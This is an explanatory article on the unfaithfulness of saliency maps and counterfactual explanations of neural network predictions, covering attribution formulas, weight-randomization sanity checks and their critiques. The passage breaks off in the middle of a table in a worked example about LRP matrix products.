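# Unfaithfulness of saliency maps and counterfactual explanations of neural network predictions

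## What do these explanations claim, and when is one unfaithful?

A saliency map gives a score to each part of a neural network's input, such as each pixel of an image, each word of a text, or each column of a table. People usually view it as a heat map over the input and read the bright parts as the ones that mattered to the network's prediction. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually close to the original, for which the network gives a different output. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have led to approval. Researchers developed both because the networks are too large for anyone to read. Either kind of explanation is unfaithful when it misrepresents how the network reached its prediction.

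Feature attribution methods give each input feature a score for one prediction, and a saliency map shows these scores visually. Most explanation methods in common use appeared within a few years of each other. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed saliency maps for image classifiers, and by the end of 2017 the field also had Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and a standard recipe for counterfactuals. The first three still take up much of *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026).

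### Six ways to score the parts of an input

A trained classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of d numbers x₁ to x_d, and returns one score for each class. For example, an image network takes pixel values and returns a score for "greyhound", another for "soup bowl", and so on. Below, f(x) is the score for the class under discussion.

The gradient of f at x is a list of slopes, one per input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score would rise or fall if that number increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. Software can compute all the slopes in a single pass backwards through the network, which is why so many explanation methods start from them.

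The gradient map is this list of slopes, often with the signs dropped:

scoreᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the input, which in a linear model gives exactly the feature's contribution to the sum:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

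scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The baseline x′ is the reference input that represents absent features, often an all-black picture for images. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, so the method divides the difference between the two predictions among the input's features.

SHAP also divides up a difference, but it borrows the rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat features as players who arrive one at a time, and give each feature the average change in the score at the moment of its arrival, over all possible orders:

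scoreᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here v(S) is the model's expected score when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with features missing, so the missing features need replacement values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction given the known features, and offer simpler approximations, such as filling the gaps with values drawn independently from the data or with a single average. Sarpong and Commey argue that the choice of replacement values is often the most consequential one in the calculation. Twenty features give more than a million possible sets, so software works from a sample of them.

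Guided backpropagation came from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, who wanted to picture the features that their image networks had learned. It alters the backward pass. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. At each such unit, guided backpropagation passes the backward signal R on only if the unit's original input a was positive and R is itself positive:

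R passed on = R · 1(a > 0) · 1(R > 0)

An ordinary gradient uses only the condition on a. The extra condition removes a lot of visual noise, but with it the result is no longer the gradient of any particular function.

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids A¹, A², … that each respond to some visual pattern. They weight each grid by its average slope, add the grids up and discard the negative values:

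map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ), where wₖ is the average of ∂f / ∂Aᵏ over the grid

In the networks they used, this gives a coarse map of 14 by 14 cells, which the user then stretches over the image.

All six methods produce the same kind of picture, but brightness doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. In a gradient map, a bright pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the score. In an Integrated Gradients or SHAP map, it means that the pixel accounts for a large share of the difference between the prediction for this input and the prediction for a baseline input. In Grad-CAM, a bright patch means that patterns that raise the class score were active around that location.

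Integrated Gradients and SHAP may divide the same gap differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input, and only the smaller number affects the output. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs can be changed from their baseline values, and it gives each input half the credit because the output doesn't rise until both have been changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between these two answers is "somewhat subjective", but they argued that Integrated Gradients is the natural choice among methods that follow a path. Other researchers found counterexamples to their claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated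 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given four separate lists of requirements that single it out within a class of methods. A user who prefers other requirements can still reasonably prefer SHAP.

### The search for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the prediction, and it involves no scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, as part of an argument about European data protection law. Their example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. This kind of explanation appealed to them because it gives people something to act on or contest, and because the lender need not reveal the model.

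To find one, they hold the model's weights fixed and look for the input c that minimises

λ · (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

where x is the original input, y′ is the target output and d is a measure of distance. The squared term is a penalty for missing the target and the distance term is a penalty for straying from the original. The search raises λ step by step until f(c) is close enough to y′. Since it may get stuck in a poor solution, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result, though they suggest that the others may be worth showing as well.

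As a default distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum of the absolute changes, with each change divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features. The choice of distance can greatly change the counterfactual for the same student and network, as their experiment on law school admissions data shows. A small neural network predicted students' first-year grades from earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and the counterfactuals showed what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. Under plain squared distance, the nearest counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 5.3, well outside the normal range, and an exam score of 28.9. After they rescaled each feature by its spread, it was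 a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

A counterfactual is easier to check than a heat map. It is valid if the model gives it the target output, which anyone with access to the model can test with a single run. This test doesn't show whether the change found by the search is a good account of the original decision, and there are usually several candidates. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines an explanation slightly differently, as a set of features, none of which can be dropped, that flips the decision when typical values replace them. It lists three explanations for a single refused credit application: the loan amount was above average, the income was below average, and the credit score was below average. Replacing any one of these with a typical value would have changed the outcome, so an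 applicant who hears only one explanation hears a true one but doesn't learn about the other two.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Most of the later debate relies on this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasons.

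Jacovi and Goldberg show that an explanation can help users without being faithful by imagining a system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. Yet the highlights would have no connection with the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that neither human ratings nor human performance can serve as evidence of faithfulness.

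An explanation can look odd and still be faithful. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives the example of a heat map on which a classifier of film reviews seems to rely on "the" and "a" instead of "awesome" and "great". The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may have picked up a quirk of its training data, in which case the explanation is right. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a real example with VGG-16, an image network from 2014. Given a photograph of a dog next to a book, the network classified it as "greyhound" with a probability of 35 per cent. The gradient map highlighted the dog and some of the area around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Few people would believe that the network recognises greyhounds by books, but the maps don't rule it out, and Molnar notes that there is no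 ground truth to compare them with.

Lyu and colleagues reviewed more than 110 methods and found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness; researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it goes wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. That seems the sensible way to read the evidence, and it makes a single counterexample less damaging than it may look. It also means that anyone who recommends a method should say where it works.

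### Four ways to be unfaithful

Critics of these methods have rather different faults in mind when they use the word.

The most basic fault in an explanation is that it ignores the model. Lyu and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a researcher asks people which features they would use and presents their answers as the model's. The resulting explanation would be perfectly plausible but would stay the same whatever the model did. Real methods can unintentionally come close to this. Researchers usually check for it with a randomisation test, in which they scramble the model's weights and see whether the saliency map changes.

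An explanation may also credit features that the model does not use. Suppose a lending model uses a person's annual income but ignores a second column, monthly income, which is always one twelfth of the annual figure. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, each column receives half the credit, because knowing either figure reveals the other and so changes the expected prediction by the same amount. If the software instead fills in missing columns independently, the monthly column gets zero. Sarpong and Commey report a long-running dispute over which version is right. One side objects that the first treats correlation as influence, and the other that the second tests the model on impossible people, such as someone with a high monthly income and a low annual one. In this example, though, the first version clearly misrepresents what the model uses.

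An explanation can also be unfaithful by leaving out features that the model uses. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero. If a network recognised pandas by their black ears, the ears would be blank on the map. Counterfactuals omit features more routinely, because the search looks for a small change and leaves everything else as it was. In the law school experiment, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race and those for white students did not, although the network took race as an input for everyone. Wachter and colleagues rightly conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the decision, but that the absence of such a change is not evidence that race had no effect.

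The remaining fault, and the hardest to define, is that an explanation can be true of the model as a function from inputs to outputs and still mislead about the reason for a decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare two decision rules for a case in which features A and B are both present. One rule approves if either is present, the other only if both are. SHAP correctly gives A and B a score of 0.5 each under both rules. But an applicant who lost A would still be approved under the first rule and not under the second. In another of their examples, SHAP accurately scores three features' contributions to a model's numerical output as 6, 6 and 10, but the feature with the 10 has no effect on the decision, because the other two are enough to put the output over the threshold. These scores mislead only if they are read as an explanation of the decision.

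This last complaint could extend to models that compute the same function by different internal steps. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which return the same list by different procedures. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to capture such differences.

### A model with nothing to hide

Some of the disagreement between methods has nothing to do with the obscurity of neural networks. It already appears in a model that fits on one line:

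f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a small network whose output is the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. Here, both inputs lie between 0 and 1. At the point (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the output is 1.

The function is flat there, so the gradient map and gradient times input are both (0, 0). Removing either input alone also has no effect, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. These results are correct about small changes and single removals, but anyone who reads them as importance will wrongly conclude that the prediction depends on neither input.

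Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) follows the line on which both inputs grow together. Both slopes are 1 for the first half of the line, where the sum is below 1, and 0 for the second half. The average slope is therefore 0.5, which gives scores of (0.5, 0.5). SHAP with the same baseline gives the same scores. Whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input averages 0.5 over the two orders. With baseline (1, 0), both methods return (0, 0) because the output is already 1 at the baseline, which leaves no difference to divide between the inputs.

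Now suppose that f is a lending score and approval requires at least 0.5. The applicant at (1, 1) is approved, and the counterfactual question is what would have led to a refusal. Any point just below the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 would do, and all of these points are about 1.5 away when distance is measured by summed absolute change. The search could return a point next to (0, 0.5), which changes mainly x₁, a point next to (0.5, 0), which changes mainly x₂, or anything in between. Straight-line distance would favour a point next to (0.25, 0.25), for a reason unrelated to the model.

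| Method | Result at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | (0, 0) |
| Removal of one input at a time | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients or SHAP, baseline (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Counterfactual, summed absolute change | any point just below the line from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0) |
| Counterfactual, straight-line distance | just below (0.25, 0.25) |

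Guided backpropagation is missing from the table because its result depends on how the network computes the function. In the version that Shrikumar and colleagues drew, a single ReLU unit computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and the output is 1 minus that. Guided backpropagation then gives (0, 0), even at a point like (0.2, 0.2), where the output depends on both inputs. This happens because the method discards the negative signal that reaches the unit on the backward pass. For nonnegative inputs, the same function can be written as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and on a network built that way guided backpropagation gives (1, 1).

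Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case, the product x₁x₂, under the heading "Disagreement Without Error". At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and SHAP both attribute 0.5 to each input, as they do for min(1, x₁ + x₂). But the product falls to zero if either input does, while min(1, x₁ + x₂) stays at 1 as long as the inputs add up to at least 1.

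## Does a saliency map change when the model's weights are scrambled?

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so replacing them with random numbers makes its predictions worthless. A saliency map that described the trained network should change too. If the map stays the same, it can't have depended on anything the network learned, however sensible it looks. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built a test on this reasoning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Researchers still use it widely, although later work has revised several of the original conclusions.

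### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they reset the output layer to random values and computed a new map, then reset the next layer down as well, and so on until no trained weights remained. In the independent version, they reset one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They used Inception v3, a 2015 image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and reset it in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

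In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images instead of the weights, then trained a new network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. It hadn't learned what makes a picture a 7, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If maps of CT scans stayed the same when a network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, they would explain nothing about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

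They compared maps by eye and with several measures of similarity. Spearman rank correlation is 1 when both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the signs of the scores. For photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges. To check these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure gave values very close to zero.

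### Which maps changed

The gradient map changed substantially in both tests, as did SmoothGrad, which averages the map over noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM also passed, but its result depended on the similarity measure. On SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed.

Adebayo and colleagues initially reported that guided backpropagation maps did not change, no matter how much of the network they reset. They reported the same for Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. In an erratum published with their code, they withdrew the claim of complete invariance. Guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but they become distorted once the lower layers are random too. Even then, the maps strongly resemble the input image. The correction makes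 one of the paper's most striking examples harder to rely on. In that example, guided backpropagation produces virtually indistinguishable maps for an X-ray of a child's hand, whether the network has been trained to estimate the child's age or has completely random weights.

When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still showed positive scores over most of the digit. An analyst who saw only these maps would have had little reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing general about digits.

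Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the main example, a photograph of a bird, the outline was still recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues had reset several blocks of layers. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the top of the network. The maps still marked the same places but no longer matched the original maps in which pixels counted for the class and which against it.

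### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no model and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs, and the two were strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges of a bird lie on the bird, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird will find the edge map convincing as an explanation.

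They explain how edges could get into a saliency map with a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image x, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest:

f(x) = Σᵢⱼ max(0, (w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

The slope for a given pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions that cover the pixel give a positive result:

∂f / ∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ, where a is 1 for a positive result and 0 otherwise

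In an even patch of sky, all nine results have the same sign, so every pixel there gets the same slope. At an edge, some results are positive and some are not, so the slope differs from the slope at surrounding pixels. This happens with both random and trained filter weights, so the outline comes from the image and the network's convolutional design.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that a similar principle holds in deeper networks. The derivation can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to the plain gradient, which passed their tests on deep networks.

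### Signs and black pixels

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input keep the outline because both multiply gradients by the input. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of the gradient, the image's structure still dominated the result, especially for images like MNIST digits, in which most pixels are zero.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, argued in *A Note about* that the measurements had made their method look worse than it was. They were replying to a workshop paper by Adebayo and three co-authors, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had found that trained and random networks produce similar explanations. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives these pixels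 a score of zero for any network, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation of unsigned maps towards 1. Two lists of otherwise random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zeros in the same places.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying the images by random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the input. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero. The sum of the scores also shrank towards zero as the network's confidence in the original class fell, but the usual display does not show this because it rescales every map to the same range of brightness.

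Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the experiment did not show Integrated Gradients to be insensitive, not that it is trustworthy. They also concede that people look at the pictures and not the numbers. Their reply is convincing about the scores, but anyone who looks at an unsigned heat map still faces the problem Adebayo and colleagues described.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed the role of the multiplier by removing it. On an Inception network, Integrated Gradients maps without the multiplier looked random from the third reset layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the standard maps. They repeated the test on BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews. Both versions of the map changed as soon as the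 first layer was reset. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and a word's score is the sum over its list, so positive and negative contributions tend to cancel out and leave no outline. The worst known failure of Integrated Gradients in the weight test is therefore largely limited to images.

### When a map ought to stay the same

The test assumes that a faithful map would change when the weights are scrambled. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this assumption is weak for MNIST because the digit is the only thing in the image. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may do so too, in which case similar maps would be correct for both. ImageNet photographs often have a milder version of this problem because they show one object in the middle of the frame.

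In the terms of causal inference, the choice of task confounds the comparison, because it determines both the trained network and the images. Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the difference between the maps over all the tasks t that an image x might belong to:

effect(x) = Σₜ P(t | x) · ( S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′) )

Here S(x; Mₜ) is the map for a network trained on task t and S(x; M′) is the map for a random one. The 2018 test is the special case where the sum includes only natural tasks.

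They then designed tasks on which the two maps should differ. In one, they cut the bottom half off half of the MNIST images and trained a network to distinguish the cut images from the whole ones. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. In a third, they placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the same group of classes. Guided backpropagation gave different maps for the trained and random networks on all of these tasks, and the plain gradient did equally well. In the example they show from the third task, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the random one.

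This shows that guided backpropagation maps depend at least partly on the model, which fits the erratum. It is weaker evidence that the method is safe to use, because Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods and judged the maps by eye, and most users have ordinary photographs or scans, where the original results still apply. Their findings count more against the test itself, since both methods pass once the task is suitable, and the test then gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Results also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), a smoothed form of guided backpropagation failed the weight test on one detector, Faster R-CNN, but passed on others.

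Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found another reason why faithful maps might stay partly the same. The cascading test starts at the output, so the lower layers are still trained for most of its steps. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. When Binder and colleagues kept the trained lower layers of VGG-16 and randomized everything from layer 12 upwards, the maps still marked faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and still left out grass and the surface of a lake.

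Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units has activations at least K times as large as those of another group, and random weights with mean zero connect both groups to the next layer. Binder and colleagues prove that the probability that the weaker group contributes more is the tail probability beyond K of a Cauchy distribution whose scale is the square root of the ratio of the groups' sizes. For two groups of equal size and K = 10, this probability is about 3 per cent.

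Randomizing one layer's weights may barely change the output of a network with skip connections, which carry activations around the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A saliency map that changed completely in such a case would be unfaithful. This argument applies only to partial randomization and doesn't justify a map that looks the same after every layer has been randomized.

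### Noise scores well

Researchers often use the weight test to rank methods, treating a larger change in the map as better. Binder and colleagues compared this ranking with the results of a perturbation test on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. They replaced the patches that each map rated highest with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although it ranks below them in the weight test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit, also did clearly better than those three methods. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation tests have weaknesses too, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is wrong.

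The formula for SSIM gives a stronger reason to distrust the weight test's ranking. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. Since low similarity counts as a good result, a method that returned fresh noise every time would get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do behave rather like noise, so part of the gradient map's good result in 2018 may have come from its noisiness. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether resetting the weights has any effect on the map, and not to rank the methods that pass. The version published in 2023 is a little milder in tone and warns against treating the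 test as "a primary criterion" for choosing methods.

Two of the same researchers later helped to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which offers two revised versions. Smooth MPRT (short for "model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before the comparison. With much of the noise removed, the gradient-based maps from before and after the reset were more similar than they had seemed, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

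Efficient MPRT no longer compares the two maps pixel by pixel. It resets the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = ( ξ(map after) − ξ(map before) ) / ξ(map before)

Here ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. It is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over the range. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first on every network and dataset. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one version of LRP ranked below random scores by small margins.

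Efficient MPRT also misses some changes, because it relies on a histogram, which records how many pixels have each score but not where those pixels are. If the bright patch on a map moved from the bird to the sky without changing size or brightness, the Efficient MPRT score would be zero.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, by checking whether their results are stable under slight disturbances of the input or model and change under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The revisions usually scored higher than the original, but often by less than the margin of error. Every saliency method in the study, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that changed to some degree when the weights were random, so all of them passed the simple yes-or-no version of the test.

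### Dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) treats these results as part of a wider statistical problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for making thousands of comparisons at once. The paper collects similar cases from AI, in which saliency maps and several newer methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

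In their own experiments, Méloux and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read some property from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did well enough that no layer of the trained model stood out significantly. The probes' accuracy therefore did not show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, which would be the usual conclusion.

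The remedy they propose is a significance test. An analyst chooses a measure T of how well an explanation fits its network, applies the same method to B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high as for the trained one) / (B + 1)

For saliency maps, they suggest T could be the correlation between the scores and the effects of changing the input. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.048. Instead of using completely random networks, an analyst could reset only some layers, shuffle the labels or use a half-trained network, and each choice tests something different.

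This would solve the problem with noise, since a noisy map would fit the trained network no better than the random ones, but it might not catch an edge detector. If a trained network relies on the outlines of objects more than random networks do, the edge map would really fit the trained network best and could get a low p-value, even though the map is the same for every network. It therefore remains useful to check whether the map changes, as the older test does, alongside the new test. Méloux and colleagues call the removal of such artefacts a low bar. They are more concerned that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well, which a comparison with random networks can't resolve.

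### What a pass is worth

A map that stays the same while the network's behaviour changes completely has failed to explain that behaviour, but passing this test proves much less. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input so that the classes compete for each pixel. When only the final layer of VGG-19 is random, the modified map goes almost blank, while the ordinary one still shows the outline of a bird. The modified method clearly passes, but a blank map for a scrambled network doesn't show whether the map for the working network marks the right pixels. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, but it has since failed to identify the reason for a prediction in some tests where researchers knew that reason in advance.

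A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper called the tests "potentially useful initial sanity checks" rather than an ultimate measure of quality. Some later papers draw stronger conclusions from the tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, reports that the maps change when the weights are random, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights, which would be just as true of random noise generated from the weights.

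## Why can a saliency map fail to follow the model?

Guided backpropagation maps barely respond to the higher layers of a network, and Integrated Gradients maps can keep the outline of a bird after most of the weights have been randomized. Researchers have traced both results to the arithmetic of the methods. The same kind of analysis explains why some maps depend on how the data is coded, and why some change completely between two images that look identical. Randomizing the weights doesn't test for either of these faults.

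### Backward rules that redraw the image

Guided backpropagation discards negative backward signals at every ReLU unit. DeconvNet, an older method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, does the same but ignores whether the unit's original input was positive. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* pointed out that, apart from its handling of ReLU units, DeconvNet essentially computes the gradient.

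Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what the extra rule does in a network with a single convolutional layer and random weights. The layer applies each filter wᵢ to each small patch y of the image. For each patch, guided backpropagation adds the following sum to the map at the patch's position:

Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ) · 1(wᵢ · y > 0) · wᵢ

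Here vᵢ is the weight that connects the filter's response at that position to the class score. The condition wᵢ · y > 0 keeps only the filters that point within 90 degrees of the patch. Since the filters are random, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel on average, and the sum points in the direction of the patch. Together, the patches reconstruct the image. The class affects the sum only through the weights vᵢ, and with enough filters any set of random weights gives the same picture. In an ordinary gradient, vᵢ keeps its sign, so about half the terms are negative and the sum is noise.

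Nie and colleagues estimate that a close copy of the image requires at most about a thousand 3 × 3 pixel filters. The patches must be small. When they instead used a fully connected layer, in which every unit receives the whole image, 70,000 units gave a worse copy than 64 convolutional filters.

DeconvNet produces only noise in this network because it lacks the condition on wᵢ · y. Adding a max-pooling layer, which passes on only the largest response in each small window, restores the image. The largest response is nearly always positive, so pooling has the same effect as the missing condition.

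Unlike random filters, many trained filters respond to edges. Patches without edges drop out of the map, so Nie and colleagues call the result for a trained VGG-16 a partial recovery of the image. The map hardly depends on the class, because the units in the first fully connected layer all send back nearly the same picture, and mixtures of these pictures look much alike. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less under guided backpropagation and DeconvNet than under the gradient. Randomizing the fully connected layers also left the guided backpropagation map almost unchanged, while each additional trained convolutional layer removed more of the background. This fits the corrected result of the weight test, in which only the lower layers mattered.

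A cautious conclusion is that such maps show roughly which parts of the image get through the convolutional layers, but not how the later layers use them. Nie and colleagues go further and conclude that the maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. That is too strong for a trained network, since the convolutional layers that filter the patches also contribute to the decision. It would also be hard to reconcile with Yona and Greenfeld's example, in which guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network.

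### Products that forget the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause in some versions of LRP and in several related methods. These methods use the z⁺ rule, which divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( max(0, hᵢwᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, hₖwₖⱼ) ) · Rⱼ

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer. The fractions for each layer form a matrix with no negative entries. The method computes the map by multiplying the matrices of all the layers and applying the product to the relevance at the output.

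Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix as more of them are multiplied together. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The signal from the later layers can then change only the map's scale or sign, and adjusting the map's brightness for display removes the scale.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix of fractions, with rows separated by a semicolon:

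Z = [0.6, 0.2; 0.4, 0.8]

The upper left unit passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the lower left unit and 40 per cent to the lower right. The upper right unit passes 20 per cent to the lower left and 80 per cent to the lower right. Suppose the later layers send down (1, 0) when the question is "why cat?" and (0, 1) when it is "why dog?".

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
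|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.200, 0.800) |
| 2 | (0.440, 0.560) | (0.280, 0.720) |
| 4 | (0.350, 0.650) | (0.325, 0.675) |
| 8 | (0.334, 0.666) | (0.333, 0.667) |

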